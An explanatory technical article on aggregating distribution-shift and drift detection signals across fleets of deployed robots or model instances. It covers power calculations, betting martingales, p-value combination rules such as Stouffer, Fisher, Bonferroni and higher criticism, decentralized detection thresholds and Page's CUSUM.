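# Aggregating distribution shift signals across a fleet of deployed robots or model instances

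## What a single unit can see, and why a fleet pools its evidence

A machine-learning model learns from a fixed body of data, but the conditions it is used in keep changing. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data its developers trained or validated it on. Engineers call a shift that develops over time *drift*. Companies now run the same model on many machines, such as delivery drones, warehouse arms, cars and phones, or run thousands of copies of a language model. Each machine or copy is a *unit*, and the units that run the same model, or closely related versions of it, form a *fleet*.

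Fleet monitoring combines small pieces of evidence from individual units to decide whether the world has moved away from the training data. A *local detector* on each unit turns recent data into a score or an alarm. A central server, the *aggregator* (called a fusion centre in the older literature), receives these outputs and decides for the whole fleet. Pooling helps mainly because a shift is a property of a population of data, and the small sample that one robot sees is weak evidence about it. However, privacy limits what the units may send, and units that share software or weather tend to fail together. The best way to combine the scores also depends on how many units the shift has reached, which nobody knows in advance.

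### Three kinds of shift

Write x for a model's input and y for the correct output. The training data follow some joint distribution p(x, y), and under a shift the data in use follow a different one. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, illustrate the possibilities mostly with a delivery drone:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs p(x) change while the relation p(y | x) stays the same. Engineers train the drone's vision model on daytime images and then fly it at night.
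- **Label shift:** the frequencies of the correct outputs p(y) change, while p(x | y) does not. A pedestrian detector moves to a country with more pedestrians, who look much like pedestrians anywhere.
- **Concept shift:** the relation between input and correct output changes. The drone's actuators wear, the same command now produces a weaker push, and a learned model of the drone's motion becomes dangerously inaccurate.

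Real shifts mix these types, but the distinction determines what data a monitor needs. A pure concept shift leaves p(x) unchanged, so no test on inputs alone can detect it, no matter how many robots contribute data. To detect it, the monitor needs correct outputs or a proxy such as task success. Collecting inputs takes no extra work, while collecting outcomes usually does, so many detectors use only inputs and rely on the shift appearing there.

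A shift also differs from an anomaly, which is a single strange input. If a deer is on the runway, for example, the aircraft has to react within seconds. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, point out that one example isn't enough to make a claim about a distribution, because it can't show whether the world has changed or a rare event has occurred.

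### False alarms and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that nothing has changed, and raises an alarm when the data would be sufficiently surprising under that hypothesis. The usual measure of surprise is the p-value, which is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The significance level α is the probability of an alarm when nothing has changed (a false alarm). Power is the probability of an alarm when a change of a given size has happened.

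Suppose a robot records n independent measurements with standard deviation σ, and their mean has risen by δ. For a one-sided test, StatProofBook's *Power analysis, minimum detectable effect and minimum required sample size* gives

$$\text{power} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} - z_\alpha\right), \qquad n = \frac{\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and 1 − β is the power the engineer wants. The δ² in the second formula drives most of what follows: a shift half as large needs four times as much data.

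These formulas describe a single test, but a deployed robot tests repeatedly. A 5% test on fresh data every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within a month. Small batches can make false alarms far more frequent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulates 30 days of monitoring on census data without drift. The population stability index, a common industry measure that compares histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 samples a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Its usual threshold does not change with batch size, so sampling noise alone can push the index over it when batches are small. (Singh also reports that a correction for multiple tests reduces false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are identical with and without the correction, so that finding deserves little weight.) A robot that gathers 20 samples a day has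 far too few for this index to be useful.

### How one robot raises a signal

The easiest signal to collect is the model's confidence, which it already produces. A classifier's softmax layer converts its raw scores into numbers that sum to one, and engineers treat the largest as the model's confidence. A week of falling confidence suggests that the model is seeing unfamiliar images. But Sinha and colleagues note that classifiers are often wrong with high softmax confidence on such images.

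Newer robots run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and these models have their own monitors. *Sentinel*, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), combines two checks. One measures whether successive chunks of planned motion agree, which exposes erratic behaviour. The other has a separate vision-language model judge progress from video, because a stalled robot's planned motions can still be consistent. The evidence for signals from inside the model is less settled. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studied the moments before a failure under controlled visual shifts. A linear readout of the model's activations picked out those moments in hindsight, but according to *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues,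 2026), it also raised many warnings on clean runs.

A more formal method, the two-sample test, compares a recent batch with a reference batch and measures whether both could come from one distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. Images have too many dimensions for this, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) compressed them first and compared several ways of doing so, on batches of 10 to 10,000 images. The outputs of an already trained classifier worked best as the compressed form. The paper ran one test per output and applied the Bonferroni correction, which with K tests raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. Compression can hide a shift, because many different images produce the same output and the tests can't detect changes in how often each of those images appears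 if their combined frequency stays the same.

Neither method alone suits a monitor that runs for months and might raise an alarm at any moment, but martingales do. Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets at fair odds against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the gambler's expected fortune after each bet equals the fortune before it, which makes the fortune a martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches C is at most 1/C. A monitor that raises an alarm when the fortune reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

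Luo and colleagues built the bet out of a prediction about time. After each episode, such as one taxi run of an aircraft, the monitor pairs a new image with a random image held back from the earlier data, and a small neural network predicts which of the two is more recent. If nothing has changed, the network is right half the time, whatever its design. After n episodes with S correct predictions the martingale is

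$$M_n = \frac{e^{S}}{\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e\right)^n}$$

so a correct prediction multiplies the fortune by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The network then trains on the new image too, and the cycle repeats.

In a flight simulator test, the training data came from morning and afternoon, and the test images extended into the evening. This monitor raised its alarm after 14.45 episodes on average. A standard conformal martingale, which bets on how each new observation ranks among the earlier ones, took 161.18 episodes and missed the shift in 34 of 100 trials. In 300 trials without a shift, this monitor gave two false alarms. On a real free-floating robot, the team stuck one more white strip over the docking target after every episode. The monitor raised the alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed at episode 30.

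The formula shows that even a flawless predictor needs 13 correct answers in a row to reach 100, so an average of 14.45 is close to the minimum, and the evening light must have been very easy to recognise. The fortune tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. If the mean of a quantity has moved by 0.2 standard deviations, the best possible predictor, given one old and one new value, picks the newer one only 56% of the time. With this particular bet, the fortune therefore tends to shrink when the shift is that weak, and more data would not help.

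Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, ran several of these monitors side by side, one on the camera images and one on the aircraft's estimated position relative to the runway's centreline. Camera noise triggered the image monitor first, after 14.92 episodes compared with 38.10 for the older method, while a new airport triggered the position monitor first. Knowing the cause allowed a more effective fix. Camera noise raised the model's squared error from 0.17 to 0.885; generic retraining reduced it to 0.549, and replacing the sensor reduced it to 0.175.

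Later work has mostly fixed flaws in the bet. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces martingales that adapt to mild shifts and raise an alarm only for harmful ones. Another flaw is that the classical scheme adds every new observation to the pool used to rank later ones, so after a shift the pool fills with shifted data and the shift begins to look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) keeps the reference sample fixed and derives the exact probabilities for each next rank, which keeps the bets fair.

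*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) also fixes the reference data, and it addresses a problem for any long-lived robot. A gambler who bets through years of normal operation slowly loses money and must win it back before an alarm can sound. The method splits the starting money among many gamblers who begin betting at different times, so that one starts fresh just after the shift. When images became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the median detection delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the previous method. The delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and the paper proves that no method can avoid this if it caps the chance of a false alarm over all time.

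The size of the reference set also matters, because each bet has to overcome the uncertainty in the reference data. By the standard bound that Liu and colleagues use, 500 reference items leave an uncertainty of about 0.061 in each rank at 95% confidence. The shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves the average rank by only 0.056, so no constant bet profits from it, however long the monitor runs. With 1,000 items, the uncertainty falls to 0.043 and the shift becomes detectable.

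All of these detectors work without outcomes, but outcomes help where they exist, though slowly. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms through a monitor that scores how likely each run is to fail. They measured how often a failing run scored higher than a successful run of the same task, where 0.5 is chance. A monitor frozen before deployment fell from 0.62 to 0.536 after a switch of task and model version. A version that refitted its last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded or failed, reached 0.656. It was no better than the frozen monitor in the first ten runs after the switch, but in runs 21 to 30 it scored 0.71 and the frozen one scored 0.51. These were replays, not live deployments. One robot may take days to produce twenty-odd outcomes, but a fleet that has gone through the same switch could produce them in minutes.

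### One hundred robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of this size, in which 96 robots pooled their experience to improve one shared model, raising the success rate at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. The robots pooled their experience for training, but the same connections could carry monitoring signals. Luo and colleagues had already remarked that many robots working at once supply episodes faster, and so might catch even a rapid shift before it does harm.

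How much does pooling buy? Take a fleet of 100 robots. Each records 20 independent measurements a day of some score, expressed as a departure from that robot's own normal average. "Independent" is a demanding word here. A camera may take thirty pictures during one taxi run, but they resemble each other, and Luo and colleagues used only one per run for that reason. Now let the score rise by 0.2 standard deviations. A one-sided 5% test with 80% power has $z_\alpha$ = 1.645 and $z_\beta$ = 0.842, and the formula gives

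$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 155$$

One robot needs 8 days to collect 155 measurements. If the shift has reached all 100 robots, the fleet collects that many in about 2 hours. By then each robot has contributed only one or two measurements, which are almost no evidence on their own.

Suppose instead that only one robot has shifted. The fleet's average then moves by 0.002 standard deviations, a hundredth as much, and the pooled test needs ten thousand times the data: about 1.5 million measurements, or 770 days. Testing each robot separately is much faster. To hold the fleet's false-alarm rate at 5% across 100 tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers α from 0.05 to 0.0005, which raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.29. The shifted robot then needs 427 measurements, which takes about 21 days, compared with 8 days if it were the only robot under test.

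The same formulas cover the intermediate cases. For the separate tests, the time is how long it takes until there is an 80% chance that at least one shifted robot has raised an alarm.

| Robots that have shifted | Pooled average | Separate corrected tests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 1.6 days |
| 30 | 21 hours | 3.5 days |
| 10 | 7.7 days | 6.3 days |
| 3 | 86 days | 12 days |
| 1 | 770 days | 21 days |

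A *dense* shift affects most units slightly, and a *sparse* shift affects a few units strongly. In the table, the better test switches at 11 or 12 robots, which is close to what theory predicts. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares two classical tests on p noisy averages as p grows large. One sums the squares of all the averages, and the other uses only the largest. The sum is essentially the best choice when at least about √p of the averages have changed, which is ten robots out of 100. The maximum is the best choice when fewer than about $p^{1/4}$ have changed, which is about three out of 100. Between those limits, a third test that counts how many units look moderately unusual does better than both.

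The choice between the sum and the maximum matters more in larger fleets. To detect a single changed unit among $p$ units, the sum requires a shift of order $p^{1/4}$ times the noise in one unit's average, and the maximum requires a shift of order $\sqrt{2 \ln p}$ times that noise. These multiples are 3.2 and 3.0 for 100 units, and 32 and 5.3 for a million.

The table assumes that all the shifts go in the same direction and that the robots are independent of one another. If half the robots' scores rose and half fell by the same amount, the plain average would not change, though the sum of squares would. Robots that share the same weather or software version are not independent, so a correlated fleet of 100 may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller fleet of independent robots.

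### Three questions for a fleet monitor

The pooled tests show only whether something has changed. Arias-Castro and colleagues note that a rejection based on the sum of squares does not identify which averages are nonzero. Knowing this much may be enough for an operator who only has to decide whether to halt an update.

Identifying which units changed takes more data, as in the 21-day example above, because it requires a decision about every unit. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) treats two cases as separate problems: a single change that reaches one or more data streams at about the same time, and changes that reach individual streams at different times. Real fleets have both. During the phone-packaging run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. If that figure covers the whole fleet, each robot had a fault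 about once every 35 hours. A monitor for such a fleet has to detect a common shift while individual robots regularly develop faults of their own.

Finding out what the changed units share takes more than their scores. It also requires records of each unit's software version, camera supplier, location and so on. Suppose a monitor flags four robots out of 100, and all four have cameras from a batch that went into only eight. If the flags had nothing to do with the cameras, the chance of that would be about 1 in 56,000. The right repair depends on what the units share, and a wrong guess can achieve almost nothing. When Hindy and colleagues responded to a new airport by replacing the sensor, the model's squared error was 0.759, compared with 0.771 when they did nothing and 0.225 when they retrained the model with extra weight on recent images.

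## Combining many weak signals into one decision (1930s–1990s)

The figures for the fleet of 100 robots assumed that the aggregator receives every measurement. In practice, each unit usually reduces its data to a short report and the aggregator combines the reports, because bandwidth costs money and customers may object to robots uploading camera footage. Statisticians developed the main rules for combining reports from the 1930s on, mostly to pool small scientific studies. Researchers began studying what the reports should contain in the 1980s, when engineers wanted to link separate radars and sending data was expensive, according to *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007).

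### What a unit can send

A unit can send its raw data, a score, a p-value, or a single bit for "alarm" or "no alarm". Sending raw data preserves all the information and lets the aggregator look for kinds of change that nobody anticipated.

A score can also lose nothing, but only for one question. Suppose an engineer can write down how a unit's data are distributed before a change and after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under the second distribution divided by their probability under the first. Tsitsiklis, in *Decentralized Detection*, a survey chapter, points out that likelihoods are sufficient statistics: an aggregator that has them can decide as well as one that has all the data. If the data are normal and the change is a rise in the mean, the likelihood ratio depends on a unit's n measurements only through the z-score

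$$z = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{x}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average departure from the unit's normal level. The z-score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when nothing has changed. The price is that the engineer has to choose the question in advance. A z-score for average brightness reveals very little about a camera that has lost contrast.

A one-sided p-value is the z-score on another scale, since $z = \Phi^{-1}(1-p)$. A two-sided p-value drops the sign, so the aggregator can't tell whether all the robots have drifted upwards or half have drifted each way. Neither kind gives the size of the shift, because a p-value of 0.04 could come from a big shift in five measurements or a tiny one in five thousand. A one-bit alarm loses the most information, and the amount lost depends on the unit's threshold.

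### Four ways to combine the reports

Take K independent units. Stouffer's method, which *Heavy-tailed distribution for combining dependent p-values with asymptotic robustness* (2021) dates to 1949, adds the z-scores:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i$$

If nothing has changed, Z is a standard normal variable, so an aggregator that raises an alarm when Z exceeds 1.645 has a 5% false alarm rate. If every z-score has moved by a small amount δ, Z moves by δ√K, so pooling makes a small shared shift easier to detect.

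Fisher's method, from 1932, multiplies the p-values, or equivalently adds their logarithms:

$$T = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln p_i$$

When nothing has changed, a p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, and −2 ln p follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum of these values over K independent units therefore has 2K degrees of freedom. For 100 units, it averages 200, and the 5% threshold is 234. The logarithm gives strong evidence a lot of weight. A p-value of 0.5 adds 1.4 to the total, while one of 0.0001 adds 18.4. A p-value close to 1 adds almost nothing, whereas in Stouffer's sum it becomes a large negative z-score that cancels evidence from other units.

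The third rule is the Bonferroni correction, which uses only the smallest p-value. The fourth counts alarms. If each unit raises a false alarm with probability a, the count follows a binomial distribution with parameters K and a, which the aggregator uses to determine how many alarms would be surprising.

Now suppose that each of 100 robots has a z-score whose mean has moved from 0 to 0.3. With 20 measurements per robot, this corresponds to a rise of only 0.067 standard deviations in the mean measurement. A single robot running its own test detects this shift 8.9% of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table gives the chance that the fleet detects it, with the fleet's false-alarm rate held to at most 5%. The last column gives the chance of detecting a different shift, in which one robot's z-score has moved by 5 and the others have not moved.

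| Rule | Each unit sends | All 100 moved by 0.3 | One moved by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of z-scores (Stouffer) | z-score | 91% | 13% |
| Sum of log p-values (Fisher) | p-value | 86% | 40% |
| Count of scores above the median | one bit | 75% | 5% |
| Count of local 5% alarms | one bit | 40% | 6% |
| Smallest p-value (Bonferroni) | p-value | 13% | 96% |

Stouffer's sum is the likelihood ratio test for the dense shift, so no other rule can beat its 91%. The smallest p-value is excellent for detecting the sparse shift but nearly useless for the dense one. An aggregator that has z-scores or p-values can run both tests at 2.5% each, which keeps the total false-alarm rate within 5% and still detects the dense shift 85% of the time and the sparse one 94% of the time. The small loss in detection is worthwhile for an operator who doesn't know how far a shift has spread.

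The same division holds when units report event counts, such as the number of failed grasps, instead of normally distributed scores. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) proves that Bonferroni's method detects sparse signals if they are strong enough, and that Fisher's method detects dense signals down to the theoretical limit, at least when all the shifts go in the same direction.

Statisticians often describe Fisher's method as optimal, which seems to conflict with the table, but the theorem assumes that the number of p-values stays fixed while the data behind each one grow without limit. Under the criterion in *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (Fang, Chang and Tseng, 2022), the best method is the one whose combined p-value shrinks fastest in that setting. Fisher's method meets this criterion and Stouffer's does not. A fleet has many units and little data on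 each, so the theorem is a weak reason to prefer Fisher's method for one. A better reason is that Fisher's method holds up much better than Stouffer's sum when the shift is sparse, as the last column of the table shows.

### Shifts that are neither dense nor sparse

The best test for these shifts is *higher criticism*, which counts moderately unusual units. The idea came from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist. The psychologist had run 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, but then learned that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested testing the number of significant results itself, by measuring how many standard deviations it is from the expected number.

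The obvious difficulty is which significance level to count at. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, try a whole range of levels and keep the most extreme result. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and write $p_{(i)}$ for the i-th. Then

$$HC = \max_{1 \le i \le \alpha_0 K} \frac{\sqrt{K}\left(i/K - p_{(i)}\right)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}\left(1 - p_{(i)}\right)}}$$

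where $\alpha_0$ is the largest fraction of the p-values to consider, often a half. Suppose 12 robots out of 100 have p-values below 0.05, where chance would produce five. That is 3.2 standard deviations too many. If five of them are also below 0.01, where chance would produce one, that is 4.0 standard deviations, and the statistic is at least 4.0. Since it is a maximum over many levels, its alarm threshold has to be higher than 1.645, and an engineer would normally find it by simulation.

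Donoho and Jin study a growing fleet of K units in which $K^{1-\beta}$ have shifted, each by $\sqrt{2r \ln K}$. When β is between 1/2 and 1, fewer than √K units have shifted, and Fisher's method fails because the extra evidence from so few units grows more slowly than the noise from all K. Testing the smallest p-value works when $r > (1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$. Higher criticism has the same threshold when β is above 3/4, but for β between 1/2 and 3/4 it needs only $r > \beta - 1/2$, and below that threshold every test fails. In a later review, Donoho and Jin map out the cases in which signals are too rare or too weak for any method to detect. Donoho and Kipnis have since extended higher criticism to comparing two large tables of counts, for uses that include public health surveillance.

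For a fleet of 10,000 units of which 32 have shifted, the formulas put the limit at 1.5 standard deviations for higher criticism and 1.7 for the smallest p-value. The difference is modest, and limits derived for infinitely large fleets are only a rough guide at this size. The case for higher criticism is even weaker in small fleets. Fang and colleagues simulated 10 to 80 p-values, with between 10% and 70% of them carrying a signal. Fisher's method was best when more than half did. When fewer than about 30% did, modified versions of Fisher's method clearly beat it. These versions also generally beat higher criticism unless the signals were very sparse.

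The modification that Fang and colleagues prefer sorts the p-values, applies Fisher's formula to the smallest one, then to the smallest two, and so on, and keeps the set that gives the most significant result. Because picking the best set exaggerates significance, the method compares the result with what the same search finds in simulated data without signals. The chosen set also indicates which units carry the signal. Fang and colleagues applied Fisher's method and this adaptive version to 8,932 genes in 16 mouse tissues, looking for genes whose activity changes with age. Fisher's method found 576 genes and the adaptive version found 452, with 379 in common. The genes that only Fisher's method found tended to change in more tissues, as expected from the theory. An ensemble of the two found 598, which is another case where hedging has little downside.

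Some designs save bandwidth by having a unit send data only when its evidence looks notable. In *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, Liu, Zhang and Mei (2015) have the aggregator add up only the local statistics that exceed a cut-off. They designed the scheme for continuous monitoring, but the same logic applies to a single batch, because most of what the other units would have sent is noise.

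### Why local thresholds depend on each other

If units may send only one bit, they need a rule for when to send it. Having each unit report the best decision it can make from its own data is not, in general, the best rule. *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (Tenney and Sandell, 1981) began the theory that explains why.

Suppose the goal is to minimise the probability that the aggregator decides wrongly, and that the units' data are independent once it is settled whether a change has happened. Then each unit should compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold. Fix the behaviour of every other unit and of the aggregator, and the best threshold for unit i is

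$$t_i = \frac{\pi_0}{\pi_1} \cdot \frac{A_{i,0}}{A_{i,1}}$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the prior probabilities of no change and of a change. A unit's bit is decisive if flipping it would flip the aggregator's decision. $A_{i,0}$ is the probability that unit i's bit is decisive when nothing has changed, and $A_{i,1}$ is the same probability after a change. For example, if one alarm is enough to halt the fleet, a unit's alarm is decisive only when all the other units are silent. That is more likely when nothing has changed, so each unit should need more evidence to raise an alarm than it would if it were alone.

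Whether a unit's bit is decisive depends on the other units' thresholds, so each unit's best threshold depends on the others', and the engineer has to solve for all of them together. Even then, the solution may not be the best one, because changing several thresholds at once might improve the result even when changing any single threshold would not.

Even identical units can do better with different thresholds. In Tenney and Sandell's example, two sensors incur a very large penalty if both are wrong, so it helps to make them disagree. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives an example that needs no special penalty. It can be restated as two robots that each grade their camera image as good, fair or poor. In normal conditions the grades have probabilities 4/5, 1/5 and 0, after a change they have probability 1/3 each, and the two conditions are equally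 likely beforehand. If both robots raise an alarm for anything less than good, the best aggregator is wrong 23.6% of the time. If both raise an alarm only for poor, it is wrong 22.2% of the time. If one robot raises an alarm for anything less than good, the other does so only for poor, and the aggregator acts on any alarm, it is wrong 21.1% of the time.

The gain from using different thresholds is small, and it matters less in larger fleets. Tsitsiklis proved that with two hypotheses and many identical sensors, using a common threshold does not slow the exponential rate at which the error probability falls. Calculations that Tsitsiklis cites in the survey chapter show very good performance with about ten sensors. A common threshold also makes the error rate much easier to calculate. For 100 units with different thresholds, an engineer has to add up the probabilities of $2^{100}$ possible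 patterns of bits. With a common threshold, only the number of alarms matters, and it has 101 possible values.

With more than two hypotheses, the sensors may need more than one local rule. The theorem allows for up to M(M − 1)/2 different rules for M hypotheses, so an aggregator distinguishing normal operation, new lighting and a worn camera might need up to three. In Tsitsiklis's symmetric example, each possible bit tests for one hypothesis and can't separate the other two, so the best plan is to divide the sensors into three equal groups and have each group test for a different hypothesis.

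How the units are connected also matters. Suppose robots without a server pass a single bit down a chain, each one updating it with its own data. If there is a limit to how convincing any one robot's data can be, the final error probability stays above a fixed level however long the chain gets. When the robots report directly to an aggregator instead, the error probability falls exponentially as robots are added.

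All of this relies on independence. Without it, finding the best thresholds is computationally intractable even for two sensors.

### How much a strict threshold wastes

The two counting rules in the table show how much the threshold matters. If each robot reports whether its score is above its normal median, the shift of 0.3 raises the expected count from 50 to 61.8. The count has a standard deviation of 5 when nothing has changed, so the shift raises it by 2.4 standard deviations, compared with 3 for the sum of z-scores. If each robot reports only its own 5% alarm, the expected count rises from 5 to 8.9. The standard deviation, again with no change, is 2.2, so the count rises by only 1.8 standard deviations.

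The strict threshold wastes evidence because 91% of the robots still report "no alarm" after the shift, and a robot with a z-score of 1.6 sends the same bit as one with −2. A weak dense shift shows up mostly in the middle of the distribution, where many robots move from just below average to just above it. Those robots are still below the threshold of 1.645, so their reports don't change.

Part of the loss arises because counts are whole numbers. Nine or more local alarms would occur by chance 6.3% of the time, so the aggregator must require ten to stay within the 5% limit, which lowers its false-alarm rate to 2.8%. If it also raised a fleet-wide alarm in a random fraction of nine-alarm cases, enough to bring that rate up to 5%, it would detect the shift 49% of the time instead of 40%. The median rule requires 59 reports, which gives a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, and the same adjustment would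 raise its detection rate only from 75% to 77%. Most of the gap between the two rules would therefore remain.

Under Tsitsiklis's theory, the best threshold for a large fleet with a fixed false-alarm rate is the one that maximises the Kullback–Leibler distance between the bit's distributions before and after the change. This distance measures how quickly the probability of missing the change falls as robots are added. By that measure, the median bit retains 64% of the information in the z-score, and the 5% alarm retains 25%. Matching 100 robots that report z-scores therefore takes about 157 robots that report median bits, or about 400 that report 5% alarms.

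Tsitsiklis warns against reading such bits as provisional local decisions. The median bit would make a poor local alarm, since it goes off half the time when nothing is wrong, yet it is close to the best bit for this particular shift. It is close to the worst for the sparse shift, where each robot should report only when its p-value is below 0.0005 and the aggregator should act on a single report. This is Bonferroni's test, which detects the one badly shifted robot 96% of the time. One bit per robot can therefore work well against either shift, but the engineer has to guess which one is coming before setting the threshold.

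Reports of two or three bits retain much more information than a one-bit alarm. Tsitsiklis's framework covers such reports, which use thresholds to separate several levels. For small shifts in normally distributed data, four well-chosen levels (two bits) retain 88% of the information, and eight levels (three bits) retain 97%. There is little reason to send only a one-bit alarm unless bandwidth is extremely limited.

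### A distributed test for whole distributions

The older rules leave open where each unit's score comes from. A recent proposal, by Chen and Lin (2025), in *Leveraging Optimal Transport for Distributed Two-Sample Testing*, compares entire distributions without moving the data. Its basic ingredient is the Wasserstein distance. Picture two samples of equal size as two sets of points, pair each point in one with a point in the other, and choose the pairing that makes the average squared distance as small as possible. The square root of that average is the distance $W_2$. The integrated transportation distance combines the results from K units, or clients:

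$$\widehat{ITD}^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, W_2(P_k, Q_k)^2$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are client k's old and new samples and the weights $w_k$ add up to one. Each client is compared only with its own past, so a kitchen robot and a warehouse robot need not see similar things.

Two finite samples always differ a little, so the test needs an estimate of how large the total would be by chance. Each client pools its old and new samples, splits the pool at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the distance again. In the experiments, each client does this 100 times and sends the server the real distance and the 100 shuffled ones. The server picks one shuffled distance from each client at random, adds them up with the same weights, and repeats this 1,000 times. It raises an alarm if the real total is at least as large as the 95th percentile of the shuffled totals. No raw data leave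 the client, although a formal privacy guarantee would also require adding noise.

In simulations with no change, the false-alarm rate was between 3% and 9%, roughly the range expected when a test with a 5% false-alarm rate is repeated 200 times. Power generally rose with the number of clients. For skewed (log-normal) two-dimensional data with slight changes in mean and variance, one client with 250 observations in each sample detected the change 52.5% of the time, and ten clients did so 95.5% of the time. Chen and Lin also compared air pollution in 313 Chinese cities between the end of 2015 and the end of 2016. The test statistic was 458, far above the threshold of 191, and ten randomly chosen cities were enough to detect the difference 90% of the time. This result is weaker evidence than it appears because the procedure shuffles days as if they were interchangeable and treats cities as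 independent, but pollution tends to persist for days and spread to neighbouring cities.

The most informative experiment used handwritten digits. Each of ten clients compared 100 images of one digit with 100 new images, some of which came from a mixture of all ten digits. When a fifth of the new images came from the mixture, the pooled test detected the change every time, while tests on individual clients detected it between 18.5% and 95.5% of the time. When a tenth came from the mixture, the pooled test detected the change 63.5% of the time. Nine of the individual tests did worse, at 2.5% to 40%, but the test on the client with the digit 1 detected it 94.5% of the time.

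So pooling did worse than a single client because the evidence was sparse, even though the shift was dense and had reached all ten clients equally. Handwritten 1s probably look so alike that any other digit stands out among them, while the other clients' images vary so much that they mostly contributed noise. Testing each client separately would have required Bonferroni's correction for ten tests, but a rough normal approximation suggests that the digit 1 client alone would still have detected the change about 75% of the time. The server could probably fix this with numbers it already has, by dividing each client's distance by the spread of its own shuffled distances before adding, much as a z-score divides by the standard error.

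## Monitoring thousands of data streams at once (1954–2026)

The rules so far turn one batch of reports into one decision. A fleet sends reports for years and a shift can begin at any moment, so the aggregator has to decide at every step whether to raise an alarm. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. It began in factories in the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm as soon as a measurement fell outside fixed limits. Halme and Koivunen point out that this rule ignores earlier measurements, which can make it very slow to detect a small change. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time instead, and most later methods for fleets build on that idea.

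### Page's cumulative sum

Page's procedure, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), requires the distribution of a measurement before a change, $f_0$, and after it, $f_1$. Each new measurement $x_n$ contributes its log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the measurement fits the changed conditions better and negative if it fits normal conditions better. The running total cannot fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

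The monitor raises an alarm when $W_n$ exceeds a threshold b.

Suppose a robot's score has a standard deviation of 1 and the change raises its mean from 0 to 0.5. The log-likelihood ratio is then 0.5x − 0.125. Starting from W = 0, readings of 0.4, −0.3 and 1.2 would take W to 0.075, back to 0 (because the sum, −0.2, is negative) and up to 0.475. In normal operation the steps average −0.125, so W keeps returning to zero. After the change they average +0.125 and W climbs. Without the floor at zero, a robot that had worked normally for years would have a W far below zero by the time the change came.

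Two averages describe how well such a monitor works. The *average run length* is the expected time until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay* is the time between a real change and the alarm. A higher threshold lengthens both. Setting b = ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. After a change, W climbs by an average of I per sample, where I is the Kullback–Leibler distance between $f_1$ and $f_0$, so it takes about (ln γ)/I samples to reach the threshold. When γ is very large, no other procedure can do substantially better:

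$$\text{delay} \gtrsim \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}$$

For a normally distributed score with standard deviation 1 whose mean shifts by δ, I = δ²/2. A shift of 0.5 therefore gives I = 0.125, and with a run length of 1,000 the formula gives a delay of ln(1,000)/0.125, or about 55 samples.

However, the formula is inaccurate for a run length as short as 1,000. By a standard approximation, a threshold of 6.9 gives a run length of about 14,000. Lowering the threshold to 4.3 reduces the run length to 1,000 and the delay to about 31 samples. The formula is more reliable for predicting how the delay changes with run length, with each tenfold increase in run length adding about 18 samples. Halme and Koivunen simulated the same shift and found that the delay grew with the logarithm of the run length at the predicted rate.

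Evidence from independent streams can be added together, so one CUSUM can run on the sum of the robots' log-likelihood ratios. If ten robots all shift by 0.5 at the same moment, I rises to 1.25 and the formula gives a delay of 5.5 samples. With a threshold tuned to a run length of exactly 1,000, the approximation gives about 5 samples, and the gain over one robot is closer to sixfold than the tenfold the formula predicts.

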